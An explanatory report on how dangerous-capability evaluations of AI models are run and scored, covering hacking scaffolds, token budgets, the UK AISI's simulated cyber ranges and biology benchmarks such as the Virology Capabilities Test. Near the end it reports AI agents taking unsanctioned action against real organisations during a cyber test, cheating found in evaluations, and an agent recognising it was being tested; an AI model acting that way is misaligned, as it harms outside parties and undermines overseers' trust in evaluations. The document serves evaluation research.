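One sentence in the prompt could matter as much as the tools. Meta's instructions for the buffer overflow tests never mentioned that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, went from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 tries. Without that sentence, the tools had helped small models little. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 over 20 tries with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. On the corrected memory corruption tests, it scored 0.22 in a single try with Meta's prompt and slightly worse, 0.19, with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think that small models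 struggle to make several tool calls in sequence. If so, a scaffold that brings out one model's full ability can hold another back. For the same reason, nobody can infer Gemini 1.0's true ability from GPT-4o's results in Palisade's scaffold.

Meta's scores greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do, but its conclusion about the practical danger in April 2024 may well have been right. Glazunov and Brand agreed that models were still a long way from being useful in their own daily work. In these tests there is always a flaw, and the model knows where to send its input, while much of real security research is working out where to look. Even so, anyone who relied on the published buffer overflow scores to track progress would have seen almost no ability in a model that could already solve every test.

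### What a small budget adds

Palisade and Project Zero improved their scaffolds by hand. An attacker can also spend computing power on improving an agent. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, estimated how much this might add. With a budget of eight hours on an H100, a chip used in data centres, they improved an agent's performance on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to the baseline, without any outside help. (A relative gain of 40% would take a score of 50% to 70%, not to 90%.)

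Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, argue that hacking is especially open to this kind of improvement because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and success can pay well. They say most tests don't account for what an attacker could change. They want testers to estimate how much someone with a given budget could improve a model's performance, instead of reporting one score for one fixed agent. Such estimates matter most for models whose weights are public.

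### Changes that made little difference

A larger exercise found that scores were much less sensitive to test settings. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. For the hacking part, the testers ran two open models on InterCode-CTF and on Cybench, the harder set of capture-the-flag tasks that Open Philanthropy had called a precursor test. They changed one setting at a time and gave each model ten tries per task.

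Neither of two alternative prompts significantly changed the scores. On InterCode-CTF the better model averaged 67.5% with the standard prompt and 62% to 63% with the others. Removing a single tool had no significant effect either, because the models worked around it, for example by running Python from the command line. Without the Python tool, though, one model used 13 times as much text on InterCode-CTF and the other 120 times as much, so under a tight token limit the missing tool could have turned successes into failures. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was the only setting that clearly mattered. One model's average score on InterCode-CTF fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the other's was largely unaffected.

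These results are compatible with Palisade's. The government testers made small changes to a reasonable scaffold, and in Palisade's ablations, too, most small changes to a good scaffold lowered the score only slightly. The big gains came from replacing a poor scaffold. A score that stays stable when a tester varies the prompt a little might therefore still rise a lot with a very different set-up.

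Seah and colleagues also searched the records of failed attempts on InterCode-CTF for signs of a faulty test environment. They found such signs in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which spoiled four of the ten tries. A more capable model might have got past such faults, but the scores probably understate what these two models could do.

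### Wording and answer format

Scores on written questions also depend on presentation. Anthropic found that changes as small as replacing (A) with (1), or adding a space before the answer, could shift accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Using the same layout for every model doesn't solve the problem. An outside test suite that did so gave a misleading picture of Claude's performance, because Claude's training at the time used a particular layout for conversations.

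Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a much larger experiment, with six models, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and unnecessary refusals, so they mostly measure what a model tends to do. In a separate comparison of matched questions, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers changed scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the benchmarks. Models looked less biased with open-ended questions but scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU, which Gringras included as a test of ability. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model graded the open-ended ones, so the gap can't be attributed to the answer format alone.

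Two of the three scaffolds that Gringras tried hardly changed the average safety score. The third, which splits a question into parts and passes them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. It often dropped the answer options, so the copies were in effect answering an open-ended question. The effects of scaffolds also varied widely between models. On the flattery benchmark, this third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

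Gringras didn't test dangerous abilities and leaves open whether tests for catastrophic risks are equally fragile, so the effects may differ in size on those tests. Capture-the-flag tasks avoid some of the grading problems, but biology benchmarks made up of written questions seem more prone to them.

### Does heavy tuning just fit the benchmark?

Palisade's 95% might reflect the 85 tasks in the test more than any general skill at hacking, because the team used those same tasks to tune its agent. The team read the logs, installed software that the models had tried to use, added a program popular with people who solve cryptography puzzles, and compared several designs on the tasks.

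Part of this worry is that the best scaffold may only have been lucky. Suppose a team tries ten equally good scaffolds, each with a 50% chance of solving any given task. On 85 tasks, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, because the team picks it after seeing the scores. That eight-point bias is worth correcting, but far too small to explain a rise from 43 tasks to 79.

Tuning to the content of the tasks is harder to rule out. The usual check is to set some tasks aside, tune the agent on the rest, and run it on the held-out tasks only at the end. If an agent scores 95% on the tasks used for tuning and 70% on the held-out ones, the 70% is the better estimate of how it will do on new tasks. That estimate is imprecise when few tasks are held out. With 30, its margin of error is roughly 16 points either way.

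Held-out tasks also share the faults of the benchmark they come from. Meta's software could have generated new memory corruption tests, but many would have had the same unintended solution, so an agent that had learned to exploit it would also have passed the check on held-out tests. Only a different benchmark, or someone reading the transcripts, would have exposed the problem.

The objection matters less for tests of dangerous capabilities than for rankings of models. Attackers also tune their tools to their targets, so a success after heavy tuning still counts, provided that the tuning didn't supply the answer. It remains uncertain how much work an attacker would need to get the same performance on a real target.

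### Where these benchmarks stand in 2026

GPT-4 Turbo had saturated Meta's buffer overflow tests by June 2024, two months after their release. Meta published a successor, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), that August. InterCode-CTF has stayed in use longer, but in a smaller role. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test small models that run on local machines.

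Harder benchmarks have also become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench when it had 30 tries per task, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a commentary on Anthropic's published test results. David Slater of the security company Armadin says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) that the company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. He wants new tests to include longer attacks and measure how much effort or money they take.

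Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores were already close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but only newer tests such as ExploitBench made this clear.

Old tasks may still be informative if testers look at how a model solves them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to predict models' scores on harder, held-out tasks using only transcripts of easy tasks they had solved. In the best method, a language model compared transcripts in pairs, and the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using saturated scores alone. But testers most need a warning about new kinds of models, and the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

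Scaffolds also change what people can do with a model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that novices, and even technically skilled users, found the harder capture-the-flag tasks very difficult when they had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. In 2026, people with no security expertise could solve all of these tasks with agent tools such as Claude Code. The models had also improved, so the scaffold doesn't explain all of the gain.

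### What a report needs to disclose

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know at least the exact version of the model, the prompt, the tools, the limits on turns and text, how much of its own earlier work the model could see, and whether safeguards were active. When the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, they stated that they had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models they compared it with. They also called the results preliminary and said they came from a small set of benchmarks.

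Reports should give the number of tries and explain how the testers combined them. Suppose two models both succeed in half of all attempts. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. If a task counts as solved when any of ten tries succeeds, the first model scores 50% and the second 99.9%. This difference matters in practice because, in the government exercise, each model had mixed results on about half of the InterCode-CTF tasks, solving them on some tries and failing on others. Seah and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of samples and a confidence interval.

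The report should also list the tasks the testers excluded, with reasons, and any faults they found in the environment. If they tuned the scaffold, the report should include which tasks they used for tuning and how the agent did on others.

Finally, testers should say how much effort they put into elicitation and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Palisade's paper includes a chart of its agent's progress over several weeks. If the team had stopped after the first week, it would have published a lower score for the same models, and a reader without the chart could not have known that more work would raise it.

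## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks: budgets, solved tests and setup errors

Palisade's score rose as people improved the scaffold. A score can also rise when the scaffold stays the same and testers let the model work for longer. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its simulated networks, called cyber ranges. During 2026, models completed three of these networks that no earlier model had finished.

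### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, while an attack on a company links many steps across many machines. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test a whole sequence. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from the first survey to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Recent models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

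The model processes its working history again before each new action, and all of those tokens count towards the 100 million allowed. With a history of 100,000 tokens, that budget covers about 1,000 actions. The 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows on its easier capture-the-flag tasks would cover about 25 actions with the same history.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic restricted access, became the first to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

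Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Its finish rate on the 32-step attack was much lower, at 3 in 10, partly because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish the attack only 3% of the time. A 96.3% chance per step would give a 30% finish rate, and 98.4% would give 60%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one. But a model may be close to finishing regularly while it still scores zero on completed attacks, which is a good reason to count completed steps as well.

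A later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. On its own, this is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results over ten attempts each would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

An attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

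1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, though. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to 99%. Five attempts could also use 500 million tokens. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder. The calculation better fits an attacker who tries five similar companies and needs to get into only one.

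The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

### Performance as a curve over tokens

Mythos Preview was still making progress when its attempts reached the 100 million token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied how such limits affect scores on seven benchmarks. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. They argue that testers should report a curve showing how performance changes with the number of tokens used, because a single score is only one point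 on that curve.

To draw the curve, a tester records how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. The height of the curve at any budget is the share of attempts that succeeded within that budget. Suppose one of five attempts succeeds after 2 million tokens, another after 8 million and a third after 30 million, while two never succeed. The score is 0% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. One set of long attempts therefore also shows roughly what the score would have been at any smaller budget, as long as the model doesn't change how it works depending on its budget.

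The main experiment covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and five benchmarks outside cyber. Every model used the same simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other, it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced older parts with a summary. A check ended attempts in which a model kept submitting the same answer.

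The last column below gives the average rise in score between the top of the usual budget range and the largest budget the researchers tried.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
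| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, a token budget 600 times larger made almost no difference, and all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving, though the average comes from only 12 tasks and varied a great deal between models. McFadyen and colleagues think the benefit depends on whether a task gives the model something useful to do with more tokens, such as trying an idea, running a program or checking its own work. Hacking tasks give a model many chances to do these things.

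The cyber results came from AISI, which had already collected them with a similar method. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high average number of steps.

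A model can count as "still improving" with very small gains. The researchers treat its curve as level only if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the final doubling of the budget. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two extra successes out of 355 would exceed that threshold. On The Last Ones, one more step in one of five attempts would be enough. The finding is good evidence that AISI had not found the highest scores these models could reach on the capture-the-flag tasks, but those could be just above the measured scores or far above them.

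### Why a fixed budget understates newer models more

Giving every model the same token budget is fair for some purposes, but newer models tend to make better use of a large one. In an invented example, an old model solves 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 32% with 50 million, while a new model solves 40% and 75%. The new model leads by 10 percentage points at the low budget and 43 at the high one. A tester who kept the low budget for years so that scores stayed comparable would miss most of the improvement.

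McFadyen and colleagues looked for the source of these gains by checking, task by task, whether newer models could solve tasks that older ones couldn't, succeeded more reliably, or needed fewer tokens. They counted a model as able to solve a task if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models did better on all three measures, and the gains in reliability and in which tasks they could solve were concentrated on the harder tasks. Hard tasks often need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts short attempts at many of the tasks on which newer models have improved most.

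If a new model needs fewer tokens for a task that older models could already solve, the same budget becomes more generous on that task. A fixed budget can therefore measure progress on easy tasks quite well and still miss progress on hard ones, which matter more for a dangerous-capability test.

The right budget also depends on the threat model. A high budget shows what a well-funded group could achieve, while a low one shows what a dangerous ability would cost someone with little money. The curve covers both and allows fairer comparisons between models tested with different limits. On The Last Ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran with only 10 million tokens, so their final scores are not comparable with Mythos Preview's at 100 million, but a reader can compare all three at 10 million.

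Testers must also decide whether to spend the budget on one long attempt or several short ones. In the example with an 83% chance of success, the five attempts use as many tokens as a single attempt five times as long. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the short attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with short attempts. The researchers did not make this comparison on cyber tests, but splitting the budget seems a poor choice for a 32-step attack because every new attempt starts at the first step.

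Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. In AISI's cyber tests, models learned when they had succeeded. That is realistic for hacking, but it would give models an unrealistic advantage in a test of biology advice, where a user may not find out for weeks whether something worked.

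All these results come from one simple scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues present them as a lower bound on what more tokens can add, since a better scaffold might get more from the same token budget.

### Cooling Tower

The order of a range's steps can also keep testers from seeing what a model can do. Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer network that runs physical machinery, but it also contains ordinary IT systems. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections and failed to complete the range. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

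The overall score gives little information about a model's abilities. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of getting through the IT part of the range and a 90% chance with the industrial part that follows, while another has a 90% chance with the IT part and a 10% chance with the industrial part. Both will complete the range 9% of the time, but the first would be far more useful to someone who already had access to a plant's control network. In ten attempts, it would reach the industrial part only about once, so the testers would learn almost nothing about its main strength.

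The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so it must have had enough skill with industrial systems to get through that part of the range. It is unknown whether the April version had the same skill, because the test it failed was in effect a test of office IT. Its failure was therefore not a reason for reassurance about power stations or factories.

This problem affects every test in which tasks follow one another. For example, if a biology test asks a model to plan an experiment and then interpret the results, but a bad plan ends the test, the testers don't learn how well that model interprets results. Scoring each part separately helps only if the model reaches the later parts often enough. Otherwise the testers need a separate task for the later skill, and they should report that skill as untested until they have one.

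### Zero Energy

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would not distinguish between the most capable models. Its next ranges were harder. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. It took five months to build, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

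The results came out on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed; the twelfth was lost to an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

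Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate under these conditions, with a 95% lower bound of 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive, since even 12 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. But the difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

A model that fails on The Last Ones has missed a route that the builders put there. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route. Its builders tried to make the network secure and then gave the models a goal. If every model had failed, nobody could have known whether the models were too weak or the network was impossible to break into. The Astra models' success showed that a model could break in, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative.

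The token limit also affects how often a model succeeds. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. At least half of its 12 runs therefore needed more than 50 million tokens, the limit on AISI's harder capture-the-flag tasks, so under that limit it would have solved the range at most 6 times. Its fastest run cost about $50, or about 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token, so with a limit of 10 million it would probably have scored zero.

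### An error that helped the models

AISI lists several reasons for caution about these results. One is a mistake in the network's configuration, which gave the models access to internal systems that AISI meant them to reach only after getting through an outer layer. This made the task easier, so it could have produced a false positive. By contrast, the faults that testers in the eight-country exercise found on InterCode-CTF made tasks harder than intended.

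Because of the setup error, the result is weak evidence about whether the Astra models could have broken into the network as AISI designed it. Finding out would require new runs on a corrected network. But the models still had to take control of the protected part of the network. AISI also reports that they worked out and tested their own ideas, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The error does not undermine that observation, and it can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed if all three had the same advantage.

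AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary user can do. Other features of the test also made the attack easier. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software had no updates from September 2026 or later. The models also only had to gain control of one part of the network.

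Real companies can also be easier targets than Zero Energy. Most have staff who can be deceived and old systems that have been forgotten, and the range had neither. It was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on and which have different defences and weaknesses. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

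The finding supports only the claim that two models could reliably break into a small network with safeguards off and nobody responding to alarms. Specialists had tried to secure the network but had left it more open than they intended. The result is still a large advance on April, when the best model finished a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

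### What solved tests can still measure

Success on Zero Energy no longer distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but time and cost still do. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than twice the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. A range that every strong model can solve may remain useful for a while for measuring how cheap an attack has become. This is close to the Google DeepMind team's proposal to track the cost of a basket of attacks.

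Easier tests can hide very large differences between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports average scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's individual network attack challenges. But on Zero Energy, one model always succeeded and the other never did.

Irregular also measured evasion, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Evasion is one of the few skills on which the newer model showed almost no progress, and AISI's ranges barely test it because nobody is watching the network. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, given the missing defenders and the configuration error in Zero Energy, and suggests that "hardened" covers many levels of security. A range with defenders who respond might show a smaller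 gap between the two models, or a low score for both.

The same thing has happened to public benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which had separated GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview months earlier. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the model may have met some of the older ones in training. Either way, the perfect score greatly overstated how well the model would do on new vulnerabilities. Rebuilding a benchmark from recent material gives scores some room to rise again, but it has to be done repeatedly.

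When a test is saturated, a high score cannot rule out abilities above the level it measures. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that, given the strength of its preliminary results, it could not rule out the highest cyber threshold in its safety framework. A model can reach that threshold by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy range tests a similar ability. Its aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is to test whether a model can find its own path through a network that specialists have reviewed. But the range is one network with known flaws, so the models' success on it doesn't show how many other hardened targets they could break into.

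### When the tests themselves become dangerous

A realistic test gives a capable model tools, time and a reason to attack something, and the model may act outside the test. In the summer of 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this. An OpenAI test also reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

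AISI changed the security of its testing environment and said in October that work remained. Testers who face such a risk can reasonably pause their tests or remove the models' internet access, but both precautions limit what the tests can find. During a pause, developers may release models that the institute would otherwise have tested, and even a short gap could matter. For example, an institute that tested GPT-5.6 Sol but missed the next OpenAI model would still have believed that no model could solve the Zero Energy range.

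A model tested without internet access has to rely on what it learned in training and on whatever the testers have installed, while an attacker's model can look up documentation, download tools and read about newly discovered flaws. The tested model may find a way around what is missing, as the models in the government exercise did without their Python tool. But if that takes about as many extra tokens as it did for them, a budget that used to be ample could become too small.

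A sealed network may also look more like a test. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. If a model behaves differently when its environment looks like a test, heavier restrictions could change its behaviour as well as the resources it can use.

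Testers can partly make up for the lack of internet access by storing copies of manuals and common software inside the test environment. They can also run harmless tasks with and without access to estimate how much its absence lowers the score. Neither approach is perfect, because nobody knows in advance which page or program a model would look for during a long attack.

A lower score after such a change may be correct, because a model without internet access has fewer ways to find an answer it was supposed to work out. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a score drops when testers cut the connection, they need to read the transcripts to learn whether the model had been cheating or now lacks something a real attacker would have.

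## The Virology Capabilities Test and the shortage of validated biology benchmarks

Software can check whether an attack on a simulated network worked. Most biology tests are written questions, so specialists have to decide the right answers in advance, and the best models now outscore those specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, shows how far careful testers can get with written questions. Götting's team works at SecureBio, which tries to prevent pandemics and tests new models for AI developers.

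### How SecureBio built the test

Virologists learn much of their practical skill from colleagues, and exam-style questions tend not to test it. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the team therefore asked virologists for problems from their own laboratories. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate research and averaged almost six. The team recruited many of them in person at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting, because the project was hard to explain to strangers by email. Sixty-eight people wrote more than 500 questions. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

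Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and neither writer nor reviewer knew who the other was. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and the team dropped any they could answer. The remaining 322 questions, 221 of which include an image, all concern methods that scientists routinely use for beneficial research. The test omits a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous to include.

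To set the expert baseline, the team gave virologists questions on the methods they said they knew best. This favours the virologists, since most would presumably do worse on methods they rarely use. They averaged 22.1%, even with access to the internet. On the whole test, OpenAI's o3, the best model in 2025, scored 43.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. The team also compared each virologist with the models on the same questions, so that neither side had an easier set, and o3 beat 94% of the virologists.

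Those scores are now out of date. The team also tested older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert. Models had therefore been outscoring virologists for more than a year before anyone had a test that could detect it.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026, gives the latest scores. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), close to Claude Opus 5.5 and far above an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did equally well on VCT-v2, a revision that makes shortcuts harder to use. If the two versions are equally difficult, shortcuts explain little of the score.

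GPT-6.2 Astra led GPT-6 Astra by about three percentage points, or roughly ten questions. Comparisons with 2025 are less precise because the test has changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an edition with 279 questions, of which 172 need images. That leaves 107 text-only questions, compared with 101 in the original, so the changes went beyond removing questions.

SecureBio also leaves refused questions out of the score. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 80 right, its corrected score is 60% instead of 48%. This correction would overstate the score of a model that refused mainly the hardest questions, but the effect was probably small here, because four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62%.

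### Why virologists score so low

Specialists scored 22% on questions in their own field, which seems poor. This may be partly because the test defines the right answer as the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than it had expected at finding this consensus. Models are surprisingly good at it, probably because their training text contains the views of many specialists.

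In an idealised case, a question has four options, each virologist has a 40% chance of choosing the right one, and wrong answers are spread evenly across the other three. If 100 virologists vote independently, the most popular answer will be right more than 95% of the time. Real virologists share teachers and make some of the same mistakes, so voting would help them less. But a model could still outscore nearly every individual virologist without knowing anything that the field as a whole doesn't.

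Scores also depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a multi-select virology test among the company's biology evaluations. If such a test gives a point only when every selection is right, someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time will score about 24%.

SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. Testers could reasonably assume that the model was wrong when models did worse than experts, but that assumption is less safe for a model that scores almost three times as high as the experts. If 15% of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect virologist would score only about 85%. The real error rate is unknown, so testers can't tell how far above 61% a model could score.

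### What it takes to validate a benchmark

To validate a benchmark, its makers have to show that the score measures what people use it to measure. In biology, they need a correct answer key, reviewers who did not write the questions, an expert baseline, and questions whose answers aren't online. By far the hardest requirement is evidence that the score predicts something outside the test.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined what eight AI developers had published about their biology tests. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The three most common benchmarks were VCT, WMDP and LAB-Bench. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its makers wanted to help researchers find ways to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.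 LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model could usefully assist with ordinary biology research.

| Requirement | VCT | LAB-Bench | WMDP (biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Consensus of a few experts, with some disputes | Certain where the writers planted an error themselves | Mostly textbook-style facts |
| Independent review | Double-blind review; questions are private | Public, so outsiders can check | Public, so outsiders can check |
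| Expert baseline | Yes, in each expert's own field | Yes | Yes, in a 2025 paper |
| Answers not online | Non-experts tried a web search | Weak; builds on published material | Weak; resembles a science quiz |
| Predicts results outside the test | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative than the other two about the risk of misuse. One part of LAB-Bench, in which the model must spot errors that the benchmark's writers inserted into published laboratory protocols, shows why. The writers know the right answers for certain, but their errors may not resemble the ones people make in practice, and an attacker could look up the original protocol.

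Chan and colleagues point out that a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) doesn't establish that a model can take an experiment from start to finish. They want testers to separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. VCT mainly covers troubleshooting.

### Why validated benchmarks are scarce

Good questions take a lot of expert time. VCT's 68 contributors produced an average of fewer than five questions each that made it into the final test, and the team also needed experts to review questions and provide the baseline. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is cheap compared with the millions a large laboratory study costs, but a benchmark typically stays useful for only a few generations of models.

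By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated. VCT was the exception, and at 61% it may still have room to distinguish between models. But its expert baseline no longer helps anyone judge how much a further gain matters. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a model that exceeded all of SecureBio's expert scores on written questions, but the tests that required the model to carry out tasks were "less conclusive".

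*LABBench2*, the successor to LAB-Bench, adds tasks on patents, clinical trials and the quality of sources, and lets testers run a model with or without tools. But developers still use the older tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) includes VCT and parts of both WMDP and LAB-Bench. Meta wanted to know whether its model was any more dangerous than other open models, which is hard to tell from tests on which most models do well. It warned that giving models good tools might hide differences between them. Meta also left out tasks with images, which make up about two-thirds of VCT.

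Some test content is too sensitive to publish. As SecureBio explains, the more closely a test follows a specific threat, the stronger the case for keeping it private and the less outsiders can check it. Published answers may also end up in a later model's training data. Sharing the questions with a few outside auditors partly solves both problems.

Secrecy also leaves developers dependent on a few suppliers. Meta used five private biology tests, two of its own and three from SecureBio. The team behind Beam used two of the same SecureBio tests. If several companies rely on one organisation's questions, a flaw in those questions could mislead all of them in the same way.

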